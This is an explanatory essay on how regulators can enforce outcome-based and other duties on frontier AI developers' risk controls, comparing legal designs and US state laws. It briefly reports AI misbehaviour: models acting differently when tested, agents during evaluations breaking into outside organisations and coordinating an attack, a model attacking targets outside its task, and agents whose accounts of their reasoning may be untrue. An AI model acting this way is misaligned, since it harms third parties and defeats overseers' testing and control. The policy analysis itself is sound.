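# Enforcing outcome-based duties on AI developers' risk controls when regulators cannot fully test them

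## What outcome-based duties are and why AI controls are hard to check

An outcome-based duty is a legal requirement that states a result and leaves the regulated company to work out how to reach it. Workplace safety law has long contained such duties. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, from the National Academies (which advise the US government on science), cites the general duty in the US Occupational Safety and Health Act. This duty requires employers to keep their workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. It does not specify the measures employers must take, such as which guard to fit on which machine.

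Governments have begun to place similarly broad duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by revenue and by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn only a proxy for how dangerous it is, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules*. Providers of models above this threshold must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that it is unclear what those words mean in practice. To enforce this duty, a regulator has to decide whether a company's precautions are good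 enough, and no available test can completely settle that question.

### Developer D

Developer D is an invented company, and its figures are illustrative. It has yearly revenue of $20 billion and is about to release a new model with a filter meant to block help with biological weapons. D's engineers know of an improvement to the filter that would cost $30 million and delay the release.

Thirty million dollars is 0.15 per cent of D's yearly revenue, or about 13 hours' worth. The expense alone would hardly deter a company of that size, but the delay might, because D has competitors. The kind of duty D is under determines what a regulator can demand of it at this point.

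### Four kinds of duty

Lawmakers have four main ways of writing a requirement for D's filter. The sample clauses that follow are invented.

In a prescriptive rule, the lawmaker specifies the action to take: "Before releasing a model, a developer shall install a filter that screens every request for help with biological weapons, and shall keep the filter's logs for two years." Schuett and colleagues compare such rules to a speed limit. A driver knows in advance that 71 miles per hour is too fast on a 70-mile-per-hour road, and the police need only a camera to prove it. D would comply with the filter rule by installing the filter, even if it worked poorly.

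A principles-based duty is a broad standard of conduct, such as "A developer shall take reasonable care that its models do not contribute to severe harm." A traffic law of this kind would require people to drive at a reasonable speed. The developer must first interpret the standard, and the regulator then judges the developer's conduct case by case.

An outcome-based duty specifies the result a developer must achieve rather than the conduct it must follow. For example, a law might say: "A developer shall ensure that no model it releases gives material help to a person trying to make a biological weapon." The developer may use a filter, remove dangerous material from the training data, restrict who can use the model, or use a method nobody has thought of yet.

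Finally, a management-based duty requires the company to analyse its own risks, plan controls and follow the plan: "A developer shall analyse how its models could help a person make a biological weapon, write a plan of controls, follow the plan and review it every year." *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes types of regulation by whether the regulator steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a company's work. Management-based duties belong to the planning stage. One of the paper's cases is meat processing. US law requires inspectors to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which detects microbes poorly. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture kept those inspections but added rules that require meat and poultry plants to identify for themselves the points in their process where they can control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor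 it, and correct the process when a reading exceeds the limit. Plants do not need prior approval for these plans, but inspectors may read the plans and records, and a plant that ships contaminated food can still be in violation.

The terminology is unsettled. Schuett and colleagues report that writers have used "outcome-based" and "management-based" as other names for principles-based regulation, and that scholars disagree about whether the labels are synonyms. The National Academies instead classify requirements by whether they command means or ends, and by whether they target a single cause of the problem or the whole problem. In this scheme, general duties and outcome-based duties both command ends and target the whole problem. Management-based duties also target the whole problem, but they command means. In that sense they are themselves prescriptive, because the company must do the analysis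 and write the plan. The scheme has no separate category for principles-based duties, which differ from prescriptive rules in their degree of specificity.

These distinctions determine what the regulator must prove. Against D, it might have to show that the filter was missing, that D took too little care, that the model gave material help, or that D had no proper plan or ignored the one it had.

### Two meanings of "outcome"

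The sample outcome-based clause for D is ambiguous. "Outcome" can mean that nobody made a weapon with the model's help, or that the filter and D's other precautions would have stopped anyone who had tried.

Existing law contains both kinds of duty. The US Oil Pollution Act makes offshore operators financially liable for oil spills, so the legal consequence follows from the harm. The workplace duty concerns the hazard, so an employer who leaves an unguarded blade in place for years may never injure anyone and may still be in breach. The National Academies put the two provisions in the same category, although an official would need quite different evidence to enforce them. Coglianese, presenting the same scheme, separates outcomes that avoid the ultimate problem from outputs required at some point on the causal path towards it. The effectiveness of a control is closer to an output. For example,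 a building code can require that all occupants be able to leave within a set time, which the owner can demonstrate with a drill, without a fire.

When a harm is both rare and severe, its absence is weak evidence that a company is doing its job. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent with careless controls and 0.1 per cent with good ones. A careless company would have a 95 per cent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and a careful company a 99.5 per cent chance. A regulator who initially thought a company equally likely to be careless or careful would, after five clean years, still put the probability that it was careless at about 49 per cent. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, but it would come only after the harm had occurred.

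A regulator also cannot safely use smaller, more frequent harms as a substitute measure for the risk of major accidents. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) gives the example of offshore oil, where reducing everyday injuries on a platform may have little discernible effect on the factors that lead to explosions, fires and capsizings. Officials also collect data on near misses, which look more promising, but the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* warns that these data may correlate too weakly with major accidents to support an enforceable outcome requirement.

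Regulators of such industries therefore mostly enforce the second meaning, checking the controls before anything goes wrong. Britain's offshore regulator adopted a regime built on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its US counterpart requires operators to run safety and environmental management systems. Both regulators also kept many narrow technical rules for hazards that engineers understand well. European AI policy takes a similar approach. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies that sign the AI Act's voluntary code of practice to processes that keep the systemic risks from their models "acceptable". This standard applies to the level of risk, so a company could fall short of it even if no harm followed.

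### Controls, frameworks and what a regulator does with them

A risk control is any measure a company takes to reduce a risk. D's filter is one example. Others are protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), monitoring AI agents, and conducting a review before each release.

Frontier developers describe their controls in a safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. Under the European code, for example, a signatory sets out tiers of risk and explains which level it will accept. It also describes the mitigations each tier would require, estimates when its models will reach the next tier, and names who inside the company is responsible for what. The company must have its framework confirmed at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It chooses much of the substance, including the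 criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify those criteria.

A regulator can ask whether D did what its own framework says (adherence) and whether D's controls are good enough for the risk, whatever the framework says (adequacy). Suppose D has promised not to release any model until the filter blocks 95 per cent of a list of dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 96 per cent. D has kept its promise, but the filter may still be inadequate, because D compiled the list itself and a determined person may phrase a request in a way that nobody at D thought of. Conversely, if D promised an outside review of the filter and skipped it, D failed to adhere to its framework, even if the filter is excellent.

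Adherence is usually easier to check than adequacy, since an official with access to the records can compare what the company promised with what it did. To judge adequacy, the official must assess the risk itself. Coglianese and Lazer describe how US environmental inspectors check both, visiting chemical plants unannounced to see whether a plant's risk plan meets the regulation and whether the plant has followed it. Under the European code, a signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern about the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

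Officials can pursue these questions through supervision or enforcement. Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can demand information and judge when to act. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills traces the model to banking, where supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at all levels and look at new products before they reach the market. A supervisor of D could learn of the $30 million improvement before the release, ask why D had not made it and, with the right powers, hold back the release.

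Enforcement is formal action on a breach, such as a penalty, an order or a court case. It requires a legal duty and enough proof that the company broke it. In practice, enforcement overlaps with supervision. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls as the enforcement actions open to the European Commission from 2 August 2026, but a supervisor would want information and model access long before suspecting a breach.

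### Why a regulator cannot fully test the controls

No test of D's filter is equivalent to the evacuation drill that a building inspector can watch, partly because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, and while most are nonsense, people who attack filters use nonsense too. The system being tested also changes. Developers update their models, customers build them into products that the developer never sees, and AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a user's goal, can shift in behaviour as they interact with the world. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, consider such agents less predictable than human employees and add that an agent's own account of its reasoning may not be true. The regulator also depends largely on the developer for information and, as Schuett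 and colleagues assume, has limited expertise to assess it. Companies that sign the European code acknowledge that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. If it does, a good test result is weak evidence of how the model will behave with ordinary or malicious users.

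## Choosing between detailed rules, outcome duties and voluntary frameworks

Somebody has to work out what would make Developer D's filter good enough, and a legislature mainly decides who does this and when. It can do it in advance by writing a detailed rule. It can set a standard or a required result and let D choose how to meet it, with an official or a judge checking afterwards. Or it can pass no law and rely on the safety framework that D publishes voluntarily.

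### The price of precision

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards by their costs and by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while an agency or court decides what a standard such as "reasonable care" requires afterwards, when applying it to what someone did. Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to do the research first. Standards tend to cost more to use, because every company must interpret them before acting and the agency or court must interpret them again in each case.

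Suppose an agency would spend $6 million to research and write a detailed rule about filters, or $1 million to write a broad standard. Suppose also that deciding whether one release complies costs all parties a total of $100,000 under the rule and $600,000 under the standard. The rule costs $5 million more to write but saves $500,000 per release, so it recovers the extra cost after ten releases. If five developers each release two models a year, that takes a year. If attack methods and engineering practices have changed by then and the agency has to write a new rule, the detailed approach never produces a net saving. The cost of writing a detailed rule is easier to recover for a speed limit, which lasts for decades and applies to millions of drivers, than for a rule about AI filters, which would apply to a handful of companies and might last for months.

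Kaplow's other point favours rules. When people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to what they are planning, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided later. Kaplow also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, but only D knows that the better filter would cost $30 million, and only D can estimate what the delay would cost. Under a standard of reasonable care, D therefore has a motive to exaggerate both.

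In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Diver divides precision into three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined and generally accepted meanings, accessible if people can apply it to concrete cases without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted. His example is a rule requiring commercial pilots to retire, which he drafts in three ways. The first bars anyone from flying after their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other variables.

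The first draft is easy to understand, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones in the air. The second seems close to the policymaker's aim, though people will disagree about what it means. The tables may sort pilots accurately but are hard to use. Diver doubts that any fourth draft would avoid these trade-offs. If the lawmaker exempts healthy sixty-year-olds, for instance, someone has to define "healthy", which raises the same trade-offs again.

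How precise a lawmaker should make the rules therefore depends on the circumstances. Diver expects precise rules where violations are easy to conceal, as in the transport of hazardous chemicals, and where officials handle a great many cases. He expects flexible or intricate rules where a wrong classification has very serious consequences. Frontier AI meets conditions of both kinds. D could easily conceal a weakness in its filter, which favours precise rules, but a simple rule that let a dangerous model through could do enormous damage. The small number of cases also weakens one of the usual reasons for precise rules. Diver also notes that standards for granting licences tend to be vaguer than prohibitions, because officials use them to predict future conduct. Deciding whether D may release a model is somewhat like granting a licence in this respect.

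### Principles at a financial regulator

The best-known experiment with broad duties comes from British finance. In 2005 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits. The bank had sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, which disrupted several markets for days. No rule forbade this, because no rule-maker had anticipated it. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, recounts that the FSA relied instead on two of its general Principles, on due care and on responsible organisation and risk management. The case is an attractive precedent for regulating technologies whose failures are hard to foresee. However, the FSA had to show that the firm was at fault, not just that the result was bad.

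Black describes seven paradoxes in which principles have effects their supporters do not intend. A flexible duty can make companies timid, because they cannot tell what enforcers will accept. Enforcers can become timid too, particularly when politicians give little support to tough action. Vague words can also acquire precise meanings that only insiders know. The rules of London's junior stock market, for example, did not state what share of a company had to be on offer to the public, but the exchange used a rule of thumb of at least 10 per cent. Principles also leave much of the work to a company's internal compliance staff, who can do it only if the compliance system was already strong.

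Black's last paradox is that principles can help a regulator and a company trust each other, but they work badly unless some trust already exists. This may be the most serious difficulty for AI, where the regulators are new and the companies have strong reasons to keep their methods secret.

Principles are also a demanding form of regulation when an agency takes them seriously. To give meaning to just one Principle, that firms must treat customers fairly, the FSA examined products from their design to what happened after the sale, and published examples of good and bad practice. Work on that scale needs staff with good judgement and the time to use it.

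Both this approach and detailed rules failed in the financial crisis, so the crisis is weak evidence for choosing either, although it is often held against the former. Black (2010) wrote in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that its reputation had taken "a severe battering", but that detailed rules "did not fare much better". The crisis suggests that the form of a duty matters less than whether officials have the will and the means to act on it.

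### When neither the action nor the result will do

*Management-Based Regulation* offers a more practical test, based on how easily a regulator can measure results and how easily it can identify the right action. If an agency can measure pollution from a chimney, or something closely correlated with it, the agency can set a limit and let each factory decide how to meet it. If most of the regulated companies run similar operations and their technology changes slowly, the agency can find a good method and require it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based duties is strong where an agency can neither measure results nor identify the right action, because the companies then know far more than the regulator about how their conduct leads to harm.

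Frontier AI often fails both halves of the test. Catastrophes are too rare to count, and nobody knows how closely the available proxies, such as the percentage of dangerous requests that D's filter blocks, correlate with real safety. The other half is less clear-cut. Frontier developers are few and similar at any given moment, so a single rule could conceivably suit them all, but their techniques change over time. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a specific rule requiring developers to train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. They note that much work on making models refuse harmful requests had relied on this technique, but that newer research suggested acting on a model's internal representations might work better. A law that prescribed the older method would have directed money towards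 it.

Some requirements pass the test. A regulator can already specify which categories of information a developer must report about a model, or how long it must keep its logs. The test is best applied to one requirement at a time, and a single statute may need several forms of duty.

Failing the test makes management-based duties attractive, but it does not ensure that they work. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the regulator cannot get companies to take public goals seriously in their planning, the companies will probably not carry out costly plans. Black similarly objects that a company's internal processes serve its own goals, chiefly profit, and that regulation would be unnecessary if those goals matched the regulator's. Much therefore depends on what the duty requires beyond planning. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals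 must analyse that use, write a plan to reduce it and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. They do not have to follow the plan, and the public is not allowed to see it. An AI statute on that model would require D to study the better filter but not to adopt it.

### Evidence from pollution, buildings and cars

Even so, planning laws of this type appear to have done some good. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, published in 2007, compared factories in 14 American states that had such laws with factories elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Factories under the laws cut their reported toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent relative to the others, although the effect lasted only about six years. The method accounts for fixed differences between states, but the data are weak because they came from the factories'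 own reports and left out plants that used less than a threshold amount of a chemical. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, find that such strategies can yield positive results, but think these results unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make the strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

The finding only partly applies to AI. Factories release chemicals every day and can save money by wasting less, so a plan may pay for itself. D gets no comparable saving from a better filter, and no annual count of releases would show whether its plan had worked.

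New Zealand's experience with buildings is a warning about duties that state a result in general terms. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code that described how buildings should perform, including that they should keep water out. It also allowed private certifiers to compete with local councils to approve buildings. Over the following decade, builders put up thousands of homes with cladding that let water in and timber frames that rotted. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Peter May's *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, a 2003 study of the affair, traces the failure largely to gaps in accountability, because the code gave builders freedom and nobody checked closely enough how they used it. This is one case in one country, and several things went wrong at once,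 including the choice of materials. But it shows how late a failure can appear, since the walls leaked years after the certifiers had approved them, when it was too late for a cheap repair.

A company can also defeat a precise outcome measure by making its product behave differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet numerical limits on nitrogen oxides in a standard laboratory test. The company installed software that detected the test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

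This resembles evaluation awareness, except that a model may behave better under test without any engineer having intended it. Black notes that precisely defined targets are as open to gaming as detailed rules, and cites studies of how British hospitals gamed theirs. A broader outcome, such as acting "fairly", is harder to game but also harder to interpret. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standard-setting bodies could specify objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to attempts to get round a model's safeguards, instead of prescribing particular anti-misuse techniques. Such an objective could also be gamed, because if D knows how the regulator measures that resistance, it can train its filter to score well on that measure.

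### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers begin with high-level duties, such as reducing risks from frontier systems "to an acceptable level", and write specific rules where these are already possible. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers complied. They suggest that some officials might even work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would meanwhile build their own expertise, and the duties would probably become more specific as good practice emerged.

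The recommendation rests on seven assumptions stated in 2024. The easiest to accept is that frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty. They are large enough to withstand a vague duty that might cripple a start-up. They were already large companies in 2024, and Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion.

Events have also supported the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are immature. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In the same month, according to Anadolu Agency,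 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In both cases the harm came from tests meant to reveal danger. A rule written in 2024 requiring developers to run such tests might well have left out any requirement to contain them.

Regulators' lack of expertise and their lack of information should now be considered separately, because some governments have acquired real technical skill. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In simulations, the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. Few outside bodies could have done this work in 2024. But the institute is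 a research body without enforcement powers, and it depends on developers for access. A country can have the expertise in one body while the legal authority belongs to another or does not exist.

The related assumption that developers are best placed to invent safety practices still looks sound, since they control the models and employ many of the leading researchers, but that does not mean they are best placed to find their own failures. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, that its agents had probably carried it out.

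That delay also bears on what may be the weakest assumption, that judging a company's practices is much easier than specifying them. Schuett and colleagues offer little evidence for it. The assumption is plausible when a safety case has an obvious gap, but less so when a control fails in a way nobody has looked for. If a developer with all the logs can miss such a failure for a week, a regulator with a written summary has little chance of spotting it. If judging is nearly as hard as specifying, a principles-based regime loses much of its advantage, because officials will end up approving whatever the company proposes.

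The remaining assumption is that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Developers' conduct since 2024 has been mixed. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack. In September 2026 Reuters reported, following the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions were expensive, and they show that developers sometimes put safety first. But developers have themselves described the problem with their incentives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that month for industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A company would need coordination less if it could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

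As Schuett and colleagues admit, misaligned incentives do not settle what form the duty should take. They could justify detailed rules, because developers should not be trusted to interpret a broad principle, or a broad principle, because developers would find ways round any detailed rule. They do support close oversight, whichever form the lawmaker chooses. It is also less certain than the paper's recommendation suggests that regulation should move from principles to rules. Nuclear regulation in the United States, which the paper itself cites, began with concrete rules and became more principles-based later. It could start with rules because the experts who wrote them already worked for the government.

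### What voluntary frameworks have achieved

One advantage of voluntary frameworks is that a company can change its own in weeks, and the people who do so know the models. Companies can also try different approaches at the same time, so that they and governments can learn from them before a legislature sets requirements. This has already happened to a degree. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Schuett and colleagues then proposed such frameworks as one way to comply with a broad legal principle, and some statutes now make a company's own framework binding.

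The main weakness of voluntary frameworks is that a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version in February 2026. Under the revised policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, it loses influence over how the technology develops and less careful developers set the pace.

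The argument may be correct that one company's pause does little to reduce a risk that its rivals continue to create. But if so, the pledge was least dependable in the situation for which Anthropic had made it, a close race with inadequate safeguards. The same reasoning also supports a legal duty on all developers, since none would then fall behind another by obeying. However, a national law cannot bind foreign competitors unless they want to sell in that country.

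Governments have nevertheless continued to rely on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. On paper, these contents resemble a management-based duty. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company faces no legal consequence under it for appointing a lenient auditor or ignoring a strict one. The accord is too recent to have a record, and auditors could still influence companies through publicity or investors.

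Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a middle course between voluntary promises and public regulation. Governments would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be optional, and a developer that met the private body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when customers misused its models. Several bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to a technology in which companies update their models almost weekly. He also wants oversight to cover the whole company, including its research practices and internal processes, because a rule tied to a particular model soon becomes obsolete.

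Unlike the White House accord, this would give D a reason to accept scrutiny. The danger is that developers will pick the most lenient certifier, as New Zealand's builders could. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, with the government overseeing the private bodies. But officials who cannot judge a filter will also struggle to judge a certifier's opinion of it. The liability protection also means that if a certified filter fails, the victims of a customer's misuse may have no claim against D. The scheme therefore replaces pressure from liability with pressure from certifiers, and is worth having only if the certifiers are strict.

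### Four drafts for Developer D's filter

The practical differences are easiest to see if, like Diver with his pilots, one drafts the same duty several times. D's engineers have proposed the $30 million improvement, and D has decided to release the model without it. A lawmaker might have written any of these clauses:

- **Prescriptive rule:** "A developer shall screen every request and every answer with a filter that it has retrained within the past 90 days."
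- **Principles-based duty:** "A developer shall take the care that a reasonable developer would take to prevent its models from helping anyone to make a biological weapon."
- **Outcome-based duty:** "A developer shall ensure that ten specialists chosen by the regulator, each working for 30 days, cannot obtain material help from the model in making a biological weapon."
- **Management-based duty:** "A developer shall record each improvement to the filter that its staff propose, estimate its cost and its effect on risk, give reasons for any refusal, and carry out the improvements it accepts."

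| Draft | What the regulator must prove | What happens to the $30 million improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | That D skipped the screening or retrained too late | D may refuse it freely |
| Principles-based duty | That a reasonable developer would have done more | It is the centre of the case |
| Outcome-based duty | That a specialist obtained material help | It matters only if it would have changed the test result |
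| Management-based duty | That D left it out of the record, misstated the estimates, gave no reasons or broke its own plan | D must consider it, and may still refuse it |

The regulator's case is simplest under the prescriptive rule, but that rule gives it no case against a developer whose filter was recently retrained and works badly. Under the principles-based duty, the regulator can argue that 0.15 per cent of yearly revenue is little to spend on reducing a catastrophic risk. D will answer that the delay was the greater burden and that no competitor has made a similar improvement. Both sides will call experts, and D's experts will know the filter better.

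The outcome-based draft avoids that dispute, since D's reasons are irrelevant if a specialist succeeds. But the regulator learns much less if all ten fail. Suppose each specialist has an independent one-in-twenty chance of getting past the filter. All ten would fail about 60 per cent of the time, and D would pass. If 1,000 people with similar skills later tried, around 50 would succeed. The regulator could use more specialists, but people with the relevant knowledge are scarce, and D's next update may make the result obsolete.

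The management-based draft produces evidence that the others do not. If the engineers' proposal is missing from D's record, the regulator can prove a breach from documents and interviews without testing the filter. If D recorded the proposal and refused it for a bad reason, the regulator's case is weaker, because the clause requires D only to give reasons. Adding "adequate" before "reasons" would fix this but bring back the disputes of the principles-based draft, including who has to prove adequacy. Even then, the regulator would be better placed than under the principles-based draft alone, because D would have had to commit to an estimate before knowing that anyone would challenge it.

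A lawmaker can also combine the drafts. Black favours a tiered approach like this, in which detailed rules support principles in some areas and principles catch conduct that exploits gaps between the rules. For D's filter, a rule could require the logs, a management-based duty could require the record of refused improvements, and a general duty of care could cover the refusal.

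## What present laws allow a regulator to enforce

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety, and all three resemble the management-based draft of Developer D's duty. They require D to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A state attorney general can sue D for breaking a promise in the framework, failing to file a required report or misleading the public. But if D keeps every promise and its filter is still too weak, none of these laws gives the attorney general a direct claim. The European Union's AI Act lets officials challenge the controls themselves. Britain has no frontier AI statute, although its financial regulator enforces demanding outcome-based duties against banks and insurers that use AI.

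### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

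The central provision of *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires D to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how D "approaches" ten matters, including the thresholds at which D considers a model dangerous, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release. The Act mentions adequacy only as a topic on which D must describe its approach. D could write that its chief scientist reviews the filter in the week before release. If the review took place, D has complied, even if the chief scientist was wrong about the filter.

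The penalty section confirms this reading. It covers failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, and the Act provides no power to stop a release. The legislature wrote in the Act's introductory findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings impose no duty.

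D can also change its framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but no official has to approve the change or accept the justification. D can therefore openly weaken a commitment it finds inconvenient. The text does not clearly settle which version binds D before a change is published. If D changed its framework on Monday, released a model on Tuesday and published the change three weeks later, the attorney general would argue that D had broken the published framework, and D would argue that it had followed the one in effect.

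An attorney general could challenge the quality of D's filter only indirectly, and the ban on misleading statements offers the best chance. Suppose D's report on the new model claims that the filter "reliably prevents" help with biological weapons, but D's engineers have recorded a weakness that a skilled user could exploit. The state would have to show only that the claim was materially misleading, not that the filter fell below any standard. D would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and the claim was reasonable in the circumstances. It could also avoid the problem by softening the claim, without improving the filter.

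The wording of D's own promises may also let a regulator challenge whether its safeguards are adequate. A promise to retrain the filter every 90 days is easy to check. If D instead promised to release models only when their safeguards were "sufficient to keep the risk low", a court would have to decide what was sufficient to determine whether D had complied. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to make narrow promises, or to add that they alone decide what is sufficient.

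Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's general design in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and lets government verify their claims. This is a reasonable case for a first statute, since the disclosures could later help a legislature write an adequacy standard. But SB 53 gives government limited means to verify those claims. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of D's assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The Act does not authorise the Office to demand the underlying tests or to try the filter itself. The Office also cannot set safety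 standards, because it can make regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's.

### New York's RAISE Act after the amendment

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally contained an adequacy test, and many descriptions of the law still include it. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says developers had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) describes a ban on deployments that pose such risks, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes mandatory testing for "unreasonable risk" before release. All three describe the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025.

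That version will never take effect. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), replaces the entire earlier article with one that contains no ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk and no duty to implement appropriate safeguards. The official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists the same ten sections as the bill, effective 1 January 2027.

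Under the December text, the attorney general could have argued that D created an unreasonable risk by releasing the model without the $30 million improvement. The amended text makes the release lawful if D's framework allows it and D has met its reporting duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* correctly describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, but that description does not apply to the whole Act.

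The remaining provisions of New York's Act closely follow California's law, including its list of punishable failures, but a few differences favour the regulator. D must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, rather than how it "approaches" it as in California, so New York could more easily reject a vague document. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file there. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act gives the office no safety criteria for rejecting one, so the filing requirement does not work as a safety licence.

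The office can also make rules to implement the Act, a broader power than any Californian agency has under SB 53. An ambitious official might use it to define what a proper review of the "adequacy of mitigations" involves. Developers would object that the legislature had just repealed a substantive safety test, and that the Act's examples of possible rules all concern information, such as requiring developers to send the office their frameworks. They would probably have the better argument. The office could use rules about information to learn much more about D's filter, but not to demand a better one.

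### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 7 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template. Its main innovation is a required yearly audit by an independent third party, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

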